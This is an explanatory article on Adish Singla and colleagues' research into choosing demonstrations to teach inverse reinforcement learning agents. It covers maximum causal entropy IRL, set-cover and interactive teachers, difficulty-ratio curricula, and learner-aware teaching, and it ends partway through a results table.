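# Adish Singla's work on teaching inverse reinforcement learning agents by demonstration

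## What is the problem of teaching an agent that learns from demonstrations?

Adish Singla is a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, where he has a tenured post and leads the Machine Teaching Group. Between 2018 and 2021 he published several papers on teaching an agent by showing it good behaviour. His co-authors included Parameswaran Kamalaruban and Volkan Cevher at EPFL in Switzerland, Luis Haug at ETH Zurich, Sebastian Tschiatschek, then at Microsoft Research, and Rati Devidze and Ahana Ghosh, doctoral students in his group. By 2026 the group news listed by MPI-SWS is mostly about generative AI in education and creative work. *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, a workshop survey by Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026), covers its use in creative work. The group still recruits in machine teaching and reinforcement learning.

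In the teaching papers, a teacher knows what good behaviour is and can demonstrate it. A learner watches the demonstrations, infers what the teacher is trying to achieve, and acts on that inference. The problem is choosing which demonstrations the teacher should show.

### Rewards and features

The papers describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for how likely each next state is after a given action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a demonstration is a sequence of states and actions that the teacher shows the learner.

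The reward is usually linear in features, meaning that the reward of a state $s$ is the weighted sum $\langle w, \phi(s)\rangle$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state and $w$ gives the weight of each feature. In the driving simulator that Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) built for *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the features record whether the car's cell holds such things as grass, a stone or another car. Grass has a weight of −0.5 and a stone −1.

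The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted counts of each feature that the policy can expect to meet:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, a path that touches grass at steps 2 and 3, counting from 0, has a grass count of $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 = 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539$. If the weight on grass is −0.5, this lowers the driver's total discounted reward by about 0.77. Because the reward is linear, the value of any policy is $\langle w, \mu(\pi)\rangle$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are.

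### Inferring the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward function and looks for a policy that earns high reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the agent observes behaviour, infers a reward function that would explain it, and then acts on the inferred reward. This suits tasks such as driving, which people do easily but would struggle to write down as a reward function.

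The trouble is that many rewards account for the same behaviour. Suppose the driver has a single choice, at the start of the road. One option is the grass path above. The other avoids the grass but hits a stone at step 4, for a stone count of $0.9^4 = 0.656$. At a weight of −1 the stone costs 0.66, slightly less than the grass, so the teacher takes the stone path. A learner who assumes that the teacher chose well can conclude that

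$$0.656\, w_{\text{stone}} \ge 1.539\, w_{\text{grass}}$$

and nothing more. The true weights satisfy this. So do weights twice as large, weights of zero on everything, and the weights of a driver who is indifferent to grass and enjoys hitting stones.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy. More data of the same kind does not solve it, since Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rescaling a reward never changes which policy is optimal. Other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. The stone-loving reward, for example, agrees with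 the true reward on this road but goes wrong on any road with a clear lane.

An IRL algorithm therefore needs some way to choose among the candidates. Both of the central Singla papers build on maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE-IRL), which looks for a policy whose feature expectations match those of the demonstrations and, among all such policies, takes the most random one. "Causal" here means that the measure of randomness at each step conditions only on what the agent knows by then. The solution turns out to be a softmax policy, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

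$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a),$$

$$Q(s,a) = \langle w, \phi(s)\rangle + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is a softened maximum of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions, and $s'$ is the next state. Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. Gleave and Toyer point out that the model can therefore treat a demonstrator's mistakes as random, which matters if the demonstrator is human.

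To find the weights, the learner follows a gradient, and the gradient has a very simple form: the learner's own feature expectations minus those of the demonstration. With $\xi$ for the demonstration, $\mu(\xi)$ for its discounted feature counts and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\mu(\pi_w) - \mu(\xi)\big).$$

If the learner meets a feature more often than the teacher does, its weight on that feature goes down.

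In the example, a learner that starts with zero weights and a step size of 0.1 takes each path half the time, so it expects a stone count of 0.328 and a grass count of 0.770. The demonstration's counts are 0.656 and 0. After one update, the learner's weight on stones is +0.033 and its weight on grass is −0.077, and it picks the teacher's path about 53% of the time. It has correctly learnt to avoid grass but wrongly learnt to favour stones. Repeating the demonstration increases the stone weight further. To correct it, the teacher would need to give a different demonstration, on a road where it steers around a stone onto clear ground.

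A learner's false belief about the reward does limited harm if the learner really does imitate the demonstrations. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) give the standard argument in *Learner-aware Teaching*. Suppose the true weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1. If the demonstrations' average feature counts are within $\epsilon$ of the optimal policy's feature expectations, and the learner matches those counts to within $\epsilon$, then the learner's policy earns at least the optimal reward minus $2\epsilon$, even if the learner has the wrong weights. The guarantee covers only the environment and starting states used in teaching. It also requires a "sufficiently rich" pool of demonstrations, which may be a large one if the teacher picks them at random.

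### Choosing the training data

Machine teaching is the study of how to make that pool small. A machine learner takes data and produces a model; a machine teacher starts with the model it wants the learner to have and looks for the cheapest data that will produce it. For IRL, Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as finding the smallest set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ such that

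$$\langle w^*, \mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\rangle \le \epsilon,$$

where $w^*$ are the true weights, $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy the learner ends up with after running IRL on $\mathcal{D}$. The left-hand side is the reward that the learner loses by not being the teacher. Brown and Niekum chose this target because degeneracy makes the more obvious one, recovering $w^*$ itself, hopeless.

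In the Singla papers, the teacher cannot simply give the learner the reward function. The learner knows everything about the MDP except the reward, which it has to learn about from demonstrations. This restriction would be artificial for a program whose weights the teacher can edit, but it is realistic for a human trainee. Jerry Zhu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who did much to define the field, points out that nobody can hard-wire a model into a human student's head, so the teacher has to "talk in training data". The restriction is also realistic for a robot with an unfamiliar internal representation, where the teacher's list of weights might mean nothing.

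### Teaching in one batch

In the first work on the problem, the teacher chose all the demonstrations in advance. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, began from inequalities like the one about stones and grass. Each demonstrated action must be at least as good as every alternative, and each of these comparisons rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. Their algorithm samples weight vectors at random, then repeatedly adds the demonstration that would leave the fewest of them consistent with all the inequalities so far.

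It chooses demonstrations in which the teacher must decide between closely matched options. Cakmak and Lopes illustrate this with an agent that should prefer roads through green areas. From one starting point, the agent has a real choice between a green road and another, and taking the green one reveals the preference. A demonstration from a second starting point reveals nothing, and one from a third reveals only a preference about route length. On two of four small navigation tasks, a learner given optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do as well as a learner given the chosen ones. On the other two tasks, it needed about 8 times as many.

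The researchers also tested whether people teach this way unprompted. Of 40 online participants who received no advice, 5 gave an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of another 40 who were told to look for paths where the alternatives are also good. The advice helped, but most people who received it still didn't give an optimal set, which is some reason to want an algorithm that chooses the demonstrations.

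Brown and Niekum pointed out that this method stops when the volume of surviving weights is small, which doesn't guarantee that the learner will behave well. Volumes are also hard to estimate when there are many features. And if the teacher shows two equally good actions from the same state, the two cuts leave only a flat slice of the space. The slice has zero volume, so the algorithm stops, even though the slice may contain infinitely many quite different rewards.

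Their alternative uses inequalities instead of volumes. The rewards under which the teacher's policy is optimal form a region with a finite number of flat sides, each defined by one inequality. Each demonstration establishes some of these inequalities, and the teacher must find the fewest demonstrations that together establish all of them. This is set cover, a classic computer science problem with a good approximate solution. The algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), computes the inequalities for the teacher's policy, drops the redundant ones, generates candidate demonstrations from every starting state, and repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most remaining inequalities. In the driving example, the choice between stone and grass establishes one inequality, and steering around a stone onto clear road establishes another, $w_{\text{stone}} \le 0$, so SCOT would include both.

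Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grid worlds with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. At its most thorough setting, the volume method chose 8.5 pairs on average and took nearly three hours, and its learner acted wrongly in 19% of states. SCOT chose 17.2 pairs in about a second, and its learner acted wrongly in under 1% of states. The older method had therefore underestimated how many demonstrations these tasks need. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the set cover idea to several environments and to other kinds of feedback.

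A batch teacher cannot react to the learner. This hardly matters for the learners Cakmak and Lopes had in mind, which store inequalities and end up with the same region whatever order the inequalities arrive in, so the teacher can plan every demonstration beforehand. It matters more for the MCE-IRL learner above if that learner takes one gradient step per demonstration, because the size and direction of each step depend on its current weights. A demonstration about stones teaches much more to a learner whose weights favor them than to one that already avoids them. A teacher that cannot tell which learner it has will use demonstrations on things the learner already knows, and will not notice a mistake like the +0.033.

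### The learners the papers have in mind

Singla and his co-authors motivate their work largely with human learners. Kamalaruban and colleagues want to help intelligent tutoring systems teach tasks that involve many steps, and they cite commercial simulators for surgical training and driving. In their example, a driving instructor sees that a student cannot park in reverse and chooses the next exercise to address this. They use IRL to model how the student learns, assuming that people learn in something like this way. The instructor must then decide which demonstration to give next, based on what the learner can do now.

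Tschiatschek and colleagues consider learners who have their own reasons not to copy the teacher. A robot may show a vegetarian how to roast chicken. A novice surgeon may not feel safe attempting what the simulator's expert does, and an autopilot that prefers motorways for safety may watch demonstrations of the most fuel-efficient route. Better sequencing does not help such a learner much, since it would not adopt the optimal policy even if it knew that policy completely. The $2\epsilon$ guarantee assumed a learner that matches whatever it sees. Without that assumption, showing optimal behaviour may no longer be the best way to teach, so the teacher has to consider other demonstrations.

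## Which demonstrations should a teacher choose to speed up learning?

Kamalaruban and colleagues replace the batch of demonstrations with a series of rounds. In each round, the teacher observes the learner's current policy, or an estimate of it, and shows one demonstration. The learner takes one MCE-IRL gradient step on that demonstration and computes a new policy from the updated weights. The teacher aims to bring the learner's expected reward within $\epsilon$ of its own in as few rounds as possible.

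The teacher picks a starting state and must follow its own optimal policy from there. If the environment is random, the same policy can lead to several different paths, and the teacher may show whichever is most useful. In the driving simulator, the teacher mostly chooses which road to drive on.

### A teacher that knows everything about the learner

Kamalaruban and colleagues start with an idealised teacher, OMNITEACHER, which knows the learner's features, current weights $w_t$, step size and update rule. For any demonstration $\xi$, it can compute exactly where the learner's weights will land. It shows the demonstration that brings them closest to a target $\bar w$:

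$$\min_{\xi}\ \big\| w_t - \eta\,(\mu(\pi_t) - \mu(\xi)) - \bar w \big\|,$$

where $\mu(\pi_t)$ counts the features the learner expects to meet from the demonstration's starting state.

Suppose there are two features, grass and pedestrians. The learner starts with weights of (0, 0) and the target is (−0.5, −1), so the learner starts 1.118 from the target. The step size is 1. On a road with grass, the learner would touch more grass than the teacher does, which gives a gradient of (0.4, 0). A demonstration there would move the learner to (−0.4, 0), which is 1.005 from the target. On a road with pedestrians, the gradient is (0, 0.5), so a demonstration would move the learner to (0, −0.5), which is 0.707 from the target. OMNITEACHER picks the road with pedestrians because that demonstration brings the learner closer to the target.

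The rule comes from Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, who used it to teach regression and classification. They expand the squared distance after the update into the old squared distance plus two terms:

$$\eta^2\,\|g\|^2 \;-\; 2\eta\,\langle w_t - \bar w,\ g\rangle,$$

where $g$ is the gradient. The first term penalises demonstrations that would move the learner a long way in any direction. The second favours demonstrations that move it toward the target. For the grass road the two terms come to 0.16 − 0.40 = −0.24, and for the pedestrian road to 0.25 − 1.00 = −0.75. When the step size is small, the second term matters far more than the first.

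When the reward is linear, OMNITEACHER first does the learner's whole task itself by running MCE-IRL on a large sample of its own demonstrations. It uses the resulting weights as the target, then looks for a faster way to lead the learner to them. It doesn't use the true reward weights because a softmax learner with those weights would still make random mistakes and could earn less reward than the teacher.

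### How many demonstrations the omniscient teacher needs

The main theorem of Kamalaruban and colleagues is that OMNITEACHER brings the learner's reward within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's after a number of demonstrations of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. This is very fast. If each demonstration halves the learner's distance from the target, ten more demonstrations make the distance about a thousand times smaller. The theorem has three conditions:

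- The learner must be able to represent what it is learning, in the sense that some setting of its weights gives a policy within $\epsilon/2$ of the teacher's reward.
- The teacher must know such a setting, to use as the target.
- The teacher must be "rich", meaning that in every round it has a demonstration whose gradient points almost exactly from the target to the learner's current weights, so that the update moves the learner almost straight at the target.

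The third condition is far more demanding than it looks, because the permitted deviation from the ideal gradient direction shrinks with the fourth power of the final error $\epsilon$. To halve that error, a teacher needs demonstrations that are 16 times closer to ideal. In the proof, each demonstration multiplies the learner's distance from the target by some factor below 1 and adds an error that grows with the square root of the deviation. These errors accumulate, and their sum has to stay small, so ending up within $\epsilon'$ of the target weights requires a deviation of at most order $\epsilon'^2$. The proof then converts closeness in weights into closeness in reward, which requires $\epsilon'$ to be of order $\epsilon^2$.

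The constants make this worse. With a largest penalty of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted penalty can reach 100. With the driving simulator's eight features and a step size of 1, the theorem guarantees that the learner ends up within 1 of the teacher's reward only if the gradient deviates from the ideal direction by less than $10^{-18}$. In the two-feature example, the pedestrian road's gradient deviates by 0.22.

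With eight features, a finite pool of real demonstrations would almost never meet this condition. OMNITEACHER may still do well without meeting it, because the proof uses a worst-case bound at each step, but the theorem would not explain that success.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also compare OMNITEACHER with an agnostic teacher, which shows optimal behaviour from random starting states. They mention an exponential improvement over random teaching, but cite a result by Liu and colleagues for regression and classification, where the teacher can construct any example it likes, or at least rescale examples from a sufficiently varied pool. A teacher who can only show its own driving has much less freedom. Establishing an exponential gain for IRL would also require a proof that a random teacher needs many more demonstrations, which Kamalaruban and colleagues don't attempt.

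### A teacher that can only give tests

No driving instructor knows a student's weights or step size. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore designed a second teacher, BBOXTEACHER, for a learner whose features and update rule are unknown. Every $B$ steps, this teacher has the learner perform $k$ tests from each starting state, and estimates the learner's policy from what it sees. It then picks the demonstration with the largest gap in true reward between what the learner would do and what the teacher does. With a linear reward, this is

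$$\max_{\xi}\ \big|\langle w^*,\ \hat\mu(\pi_t) - \mu(\xi)\rangle\big|,$$

where $w^*$ are the true weights and $\hat\mu(\pi_t)$ is the estimate of the learner's feature expectations.

In the two-feature example, suppose the true weights equal the target. The gap is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the grass road and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 on the pedestrian road, so BBOXTEACHER makes the same choice as OMNITEACHER. BBOXTEACHER's method is sensible if the learner improves most where it does worst, but Kamalaruban and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee for it.

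### The driving experiments

The driving simulator has nine types of road, T0 to T8, each two lanes wide and ten cells long. The car moves forward one cell at a time and can steer left, steer right or go straight. T0 is nearly empty, T1 is crowded, T2 has stones in the right lane, and T3 mixes cars and stones. Grass appears from T4 on, and pedestrians appear in T6. T7 has a carpool lane, which the teacher avoids. The penalty is 10 for hitting a pedestrian and 5 for hitting a car, with smaller penalties for having either directly in front.

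For the main experiment, Kamalaruban and colleagues used 40 roads, five of each type from T0 to T7, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The learner had already trained on T0 to T3, so it could avoid cars and stones. It still had to learn to avoid grass, keep away from pedestrians and stay out of the carpool lane. BBOXTEACHER tested the learner every five demonstrations, with five tests per road.

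OMNITEACHER brought the learner's weights to the target fastest, which is what it optimises for. BBOXTEACHER was slower but still much faster than the agnostic teacher. On the carpool roads, BBOXTEACHER closed the gap in reward faster than OMNITEACHER because it focuses on the roads where the learner loses most reward, whereas OMNITEACHER treats equal errors in the weights as equally bad, regardless of how much reward the learner loses from them.

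The researchers also looked at the order in which BBOXTEACHER chose the roads. For the learner trained on T0 to T3, it mostly picked roads with grass, pedestrians or a carpool lane, which the learner had not yet met. Learners trained only on T0, or on T0 to T5, got different sequences, again concentrated on what was new to them. Nobody had programmed in this curriculum. The choices came in blocks of five, an artificial pattern that arose because the teacher kept showing the same type of road until the next tests gave it a new estimate of the learner's policy.

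A second experiment exposed a serious weakness. The teacher's reward was +1 for each carpool-lane cell unless police were present, when driving there carried a penalty of 5. A linear learner cannot represent this rule because its reward has a single weight for police that applies wherever they are, but here police matter only in combination with the carpool lane. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained the learner on T0 to T2 and then tried to teach it T4 and T8, the road with this rule.

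Neither BBOXTEACHER nor the agnostic teacher made any progress on T8, but BBOXTEACHER kept choosing it because the reward gap there was always the largest. Across all the roads combined, its learner ended up worse than the one that saw random demonstrations. When the researchers gave the learner a more flexible reward function, which adds the square of a second weighted sum of the features, the problem disappeared and BBOXTEACHER was again much faster than random teaching.

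This can happen when the theorem's first condition fails and the teacher doesn't know it. The gap measures how badly the learner drives on a road, which poorly predicts how much a demonstration there would help. A teacher could avoid this problem by checking whether the gap on a road shrinks after a few demonstrations and moving on if it doesn't, but BBOXTEACHER has no such check. An agnostic teacher also wastes demonstrations, but it can never waste all of them on one road.

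### Ranking demonstrations by difficulty

BBOXTEACHER still needs to know the true reward, and OMNITEACHER needs to know how the learner works. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, dropped both requirements. Kamalaruban and Singla were among the co-authors. Their teacher needs only two policies, its own and the learner's. The difficulty of a demonstration for a policy $\pi$ is one over the probability that $\pi$ would choose all of the demonstrated actions:

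$$\Psi_\pi(\xi) = \frac{1}{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The teacher shows the demonstration with the highest ratio of the learner's difficulty to its own.

On a road with two decisions that matter, if the learner makes the teacher's choice with probability 0.5 each time, the difficulty for the learner is 1/0.25 = 4. If the teacher makes that choice with probability 0.9 each time, the difficulty for the teacher is 1/0.81 = 1.23, and the learner's difficulty divided by the teacher's is 3.2. On an empty road with three decisions, where either lane is equally good and both the teacher and the learner choose at random, the difficulty is 8 for both, so the ratio is 1. The learner's difficulty alone would favour the empty road, where there is nothing to learn, while the ratio favours the first road.

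Why should this ratio work as a substitute for OMNITEACHER's rule? The answer is convexity. The MCE-IRL learner is doing gradient descent on a loss, which is minus the log of the probability it gives to the demonstration. In a world without chance or discounting, this loss is a convex function of the weights. If the teacher's policy is the softmax policy for the target weights, it follows that

$$\langle w_t - \bar w,\ \mu(\pi_t) - \mu(\xi)\rangle \ \ge\ \log \Psi_{\text{learner}}(\xi) - \log \Psi_{\text{teacher}}(\xi).$$

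The left-hand side is the part of OMNITEACHER's objective that measures movement toward the target. A demonstration with a high difficulty ratio is therefore guaranteed to move the learner roughly toward the target, and the teacher can find it without knowing the learner's weights. Liu and colleagues had used the same kind of inequality for a teacher that trains classifiers and sees only the learner's outputs.

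Yengera and colleagues proved that their teacher also needs on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations, under technical conditions like those for OMNITEACHER. One condition is that the learner's step size must be small, with an upper limit that shrinks with the square of $\epsilon$. This makes sense because the ratio ignores the penalty for overshooting, which is negligible only when steps are small. But a learner that takes smaller steps usually needs more of them, so the constant in front of the logarithm may grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

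For the MCE-IRL learner, the argument also assumes deterministic transitions, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If transitions are random, the loss may not be convex and the inequality can fail. The driving simulator doesn't quite satisfy this assumption, because a car that steers left from the left lane ends up in a random lane.

The difficulty ratio also works for learners that don't infer a reward. In behavioural cloning, the learner adjusts its policy to make the demonstrated actions more likely. Yengera and colleagues studied a version in which the learner gives each action a score and chooses by softmax. If the score is linear in the weights, the loss is again convex, so the same reasoning applies. They also adapted the method to settings with no teacher agent, using a task-specific measure of difficulty, and tested it on navigation problems.

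In the driving experiments, the new teacher did about as well as BBOXTEACHER. Set cover teaching did no better than random demonstrations, even though it had done so well on grid worlds. It doesn't put its demonstrations in any order, and a learner that takes one small step per demonstration can't learn from the whole set at once.

The difficulty ratio would not solve the police problem, however. A linear learner would keep giving the teacher's path on T8 a low probability, so the ratio would stay high and the teacher would keep choosing that road.

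### Teaching with one test per round

The interactive teachers so far need a good estimate of the learner's policy, which can take many tests to get. In the main driving experiment, the teacher tests the learner five times on each of 40 roads, a total of 200 test drives, to choose the next five demonstrations. That much testing is practical with a simulated learner but might not be with a student pilot or surgeon.

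In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) let the teacher see only one drive per round. In their algorithm, Teaching with Limited Feedback (TLimF), the teacher first samples 5,000 possible weight vectors, weighs each by how well it explains the learner's past drives, and tests the learner on the road where its current estimate of the learner could be most wrong. It then updates that estimate by running MCE-IRL, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, on the learner's drive. Finally, it picks a demonstration by difficulty ratio.

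The standard versions of these methods assume that all the observed drives come from one fixed policy. But the learner changes after every demonstration, so older drives are evidence about an earlier version of it. When choosing the test road, TLimF therefore gives each drive 0.4 times the weight of the next one. For the MCE-IRL step, it uses only the latest drive and starts from the previous estimate.

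Zayanov and colleagues tested this on the 40-road simulator with a behavioural cloning learner that started from random weights. They counted the rounds needed to bring the learner's loss, its shortfall in expected reward, below each of three thresholds, and averaged the counts over 16 runs. For scale, driving over one cell of grass lowers the reward by 0.5.

| How the teacher chooses | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
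|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Difficulty ratio, standard methods for tests and inference | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Difficulty ratio, adapted inference, random tests | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| TLimF | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Difficulty ratio, learner's policy fully known | 5 | 11 | 27 |

TLimF took about half as many rounds as random teaching. Most of the gain comes from the adapted inference and the difficulty ratio. Choosing the test road carefully helps early on, but by the last threshold it saves only 3 rounds out of 49. In the second row, a teacher with a bad estimate of the learner was slower than one that didn't look at the learner at all.

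The table also gives some idea of how much adaptive teaching helps in practice. Even with full knowledge of the learner's policy, the teacher was between 3.2 and 3.6 times as fast as random teaching, which is useful but far from an exponential speed-up. The first halving of the loss took 6 more rounds and the second took 16, whereas each would take the same number if rounds grew with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Three thresholds on one simulator can't settle whether the growth is logarithmic, and this learner's step size may be too large for the theorem to apply.

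These results would carry over to people only if people learn in a similar way. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) applies the approach to human learners, but it also assumes that they reason as in IRL and know everything about the MDP except the reward weights.

### Choosing the environment as well

All the interactive teachers above choose among starting points in a single MDP. Larian and colleagues prove that this can leave the reward ambiguous no matter how many demonstrations the teacher gives. Each environment allows only certain trade-offs between features. If a second environment allows trade-offs that the first does not, feedback from the second can rule out some wrong reward that fits all possible feedback from the first.

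Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), therefore chooses environments first. It repeatedly adds the environment that would establish the most new inequalities, then picks demonstrations or other feedback within the chosen set. Larian and colleagues generated 50 grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts, and held out 10 for testing. When HSCOT taught by demonstration, it used about four environments on average, and its learner lost no reward on the held-out worlds. A learner given the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments did lose reward there. However, HSCOT is still a batch method.

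## What should a teacher show a learner that has its own preferences?

All the teachers so far try to lead the learner to their own behaviour. Tschiatschek and colleagues study learners whose preferences stop them from fully copying the teacher, such as the vegetarian watching a robot roast a chicken. When a demonstration conflicts with its preferences, their learner copies as much as it is willing to rather than ignoring it, and it can end up worse off than if it had seen a less impressive one.

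### A learner that copies what it can accept

The learner is a variant of the MCE-IRL learner with two kinds of features. Reward features determine the true reward, as before. Preference features describe things the learner would rather avoid, and they don't affect the true reward. A policy $\pi$ has feature expectations $\mu_r(\pi)$ for the reward features and $\mu_c(\pi)$ for the preference features.

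In the hard version of the model, the learner sets limits on its preference features and never exceeds them. The policies that respect these limits have reward feature expectations that form a set $\Omega_r^L$, the learner's feasible set. If the demonstrations have average counts $\hat\mu$, the learner solves

$$\min_{\mu \in \Omega_r^L} \|\mu - \hat\mu\|.$$

The learner copies the demonstration exactly if it lies inside the feasible set. Otherwise, the learner moves to the nearest feasible point, which is the demonstration's projection onto the set.

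In the soft version, the learner may exceed its limits at a price. It maximises

$$H(\pi) - C_r \sum_i \big|\mu_r(\pi)_i - \hat\mu_i\big| - C_c \sum_j \max\big(0,\ \mu_c(\pi)_j - \delta_j\big),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the randomness that MCE-IRL rewards and $\delta_j$ is the limit on preference feature $j$. The learner pays $C_r$ for each unit of mismatch with the demonstration and $C_c$ for each unit over a limit. Making both prices very large, and $C_c$ far larger than $C_r$, gives the hard version.

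Suppose the demonstration shows an agent collecting stars, and each star sits next to something the learner wants to avoid completely. Each star the learner collects reduces its mismatch with the demonstration by 1 and takes the learner 1 further over its limit. With $C_r = 5$ and $C_c = 10$, collecting a star lowers the learner's penalty for mismatch by 5 but raises its penalty for exceeding the limit by 10, so it leaves the stars alone. It collects them if $C_r = 10$ and $C_c = 1$, because each star then removes 10 from the first penalty and adds only 1 to the second.

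### Why the best behaviour can be a bad demonstration

Suppose an agent can collect stars worth 1.0 each and pluses worth 0.9 each, and the possible discounted counts of (stars, pluses) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 8). The learner dislikes something near the stars, so its feasible set is only the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 8).

An agnostic teacher shows its optimal behaviour, (10, 0), which is worth 10. The nearest feasible point is (1, 0), so the learner settles there and earns 1. If the teacher shows (0, 8) instead, the learner copies it exactly and earns 7.2.

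The learner could also have chosen (0, 8) in the first case, but that is 12.8 from the demonstration, while (1, 0) is 9 away. The demonstration contains no pluses, so every plus the learner collected would have added to the mismatch. The learner therefore chooses (1, 0), which has nine fewer stars than the demonstration and no pluses.

A teacher that could do more than demonstrate could compare the two behaviours for the learner to show that pluses are nearly as good as stars. Larian and colleagues found that comparisons constrain the reward most when feedback is unlimited, while demonstrations constrain it more per query when the number of queries is tightly limited. But a learner that only matches counts cannot use a comparison.

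Tschiatschek and colleagues define the value of learner-aware teaching as the difference between the best feasible reward and the reward the learner gets from an optimal demonstration:

$$\max_{\mu \in \Omega_r^L} \langle w^*, \mu\rangle \;-\; \big\langle w^*,\ \mathrm{Proj}_{\Omega_r^L}(\mu_r(\pi^*))\big\rangle \ \ge\ 0.$$

In the example, the difference is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. Their first theorem is that this difference is never negative. This follows directly because the projection is itself a feasible point, so it cannot be worth more than the best one. The size of the difference depends on the shape of the feasible set. It is zero if the learner can accept the teacher's optimal policy, and large when, as here, the feasible point closest to that policy has a low value.

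### Teachers that know the preferences

For the hard learner, the teacher AWARE-CMDP finds the policy with the highest true reward among those the learner accepts and demonstrates it, and the learner copies it exactly. No other teacher could do better, because the learner never adopts a policy it doesn't accept, whatever it is shown.

If the limits are linear, the teacher can find this policy with a linear program. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A 10 by 10 grid with five actions has about 500 of these frequencies. The reward and the preference counts are both weighted sums of them. The program also requires the visits to each state to equal those that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states. The teacher then recovers the policy by dividing the frequency of each action by the total for its state.

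The soft learner is harder to teach. The teacher chooses a demonstration, the learner solves an optimisation problem based on it, and the teacher's success depends on the learner's solution. Tschiatschek and colleagues' AWARE-BIL method ("BIL" is short for "bi-level") reduces these two levels to one by using the known form of the learner's solution. The learner always ends up with a softmax policy in which each reward feature has a weight between $-C_r$ and $C_r$, and each preference feature has a weight between $-C_c$ and 0. If the learner exceeds its limit on a preference feature, the weight on that feature is exactly $-C_c$.

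The teacher can therefore search directly over the weights the learner might end up with, pick those whose policy earns the most true reward, and demonstrate that policy. In the experiments the limits are zero, and a softmax policy cannot meet them exactly if it can reach the cells the learner avoids. In principle this fixes every preference weight at $-C_c$, so the teacher has only three reward weights to choose.

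Even so, this problem is not convex, so a search from one starting point can stop at a solution that is only locally best. AWARE-BIL estimates the slope numerically, solves a small linear problem to choose a direction, and moves to the best point along it. It does this from two starting points and keeps the better result. One starting point has all weights at zero, and the other is based on the reward weights the learner infers from an agnostic teacher.

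### Results when the teacher knows the preferences

The test environment is a grid with two stars worth 1.0, two pluses worth 0.9 and two dots worth 0.2. Objects reappear at once, so the best plan is to go to a good one and stay there. The discount factor is 0.99, and each collection has a 10% chance of ending the episode. An agent that started on a star and stayed there would earn $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.9) = 9.17$, compared with 8.26 on a plus and 1.83 on a dot.

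Coloured cells, called distractors, create the conflict. One green distractor is on a star's cell and another is one cell from a star, while yellow distractors are one and two cells from the pluses. Learner L1 has no preferences. L2 avoids green distractors and the cells next to them. L3 also avoids cells two steps from green distractors, as well as the yellow distractors themselves. L4 avoids all of these and the cells next to yellow distractors, and L5 also avoids cells two steps from yellow distractors.

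Tschiatschek and colleagues averaged each learner's reward over 10 random worlds, each 10 by 10 cells. The table shows their main setting and the setting in which the learner cares least about its preferences.

| Learner | Agnostic, $C_r=5$, $C_c=10$ | Aware, $C_r=5$, $C_c=10$ | Agnostic, $C_r=10$, $C_c=1$ | Aware, $C_r=10$, $C_c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7.99 | 8.00 | 8.36 | 8.33 |
| L2 | 0.01 | 7.20 | 8.39 | 8.36 |
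| L3 | 0.01 | 4.86 | 8.46 | 8.44 |
| L4 | 0.01 | 3.15 | 8.46 | 8.44 |
| L5 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 8.49 | 8.46 |

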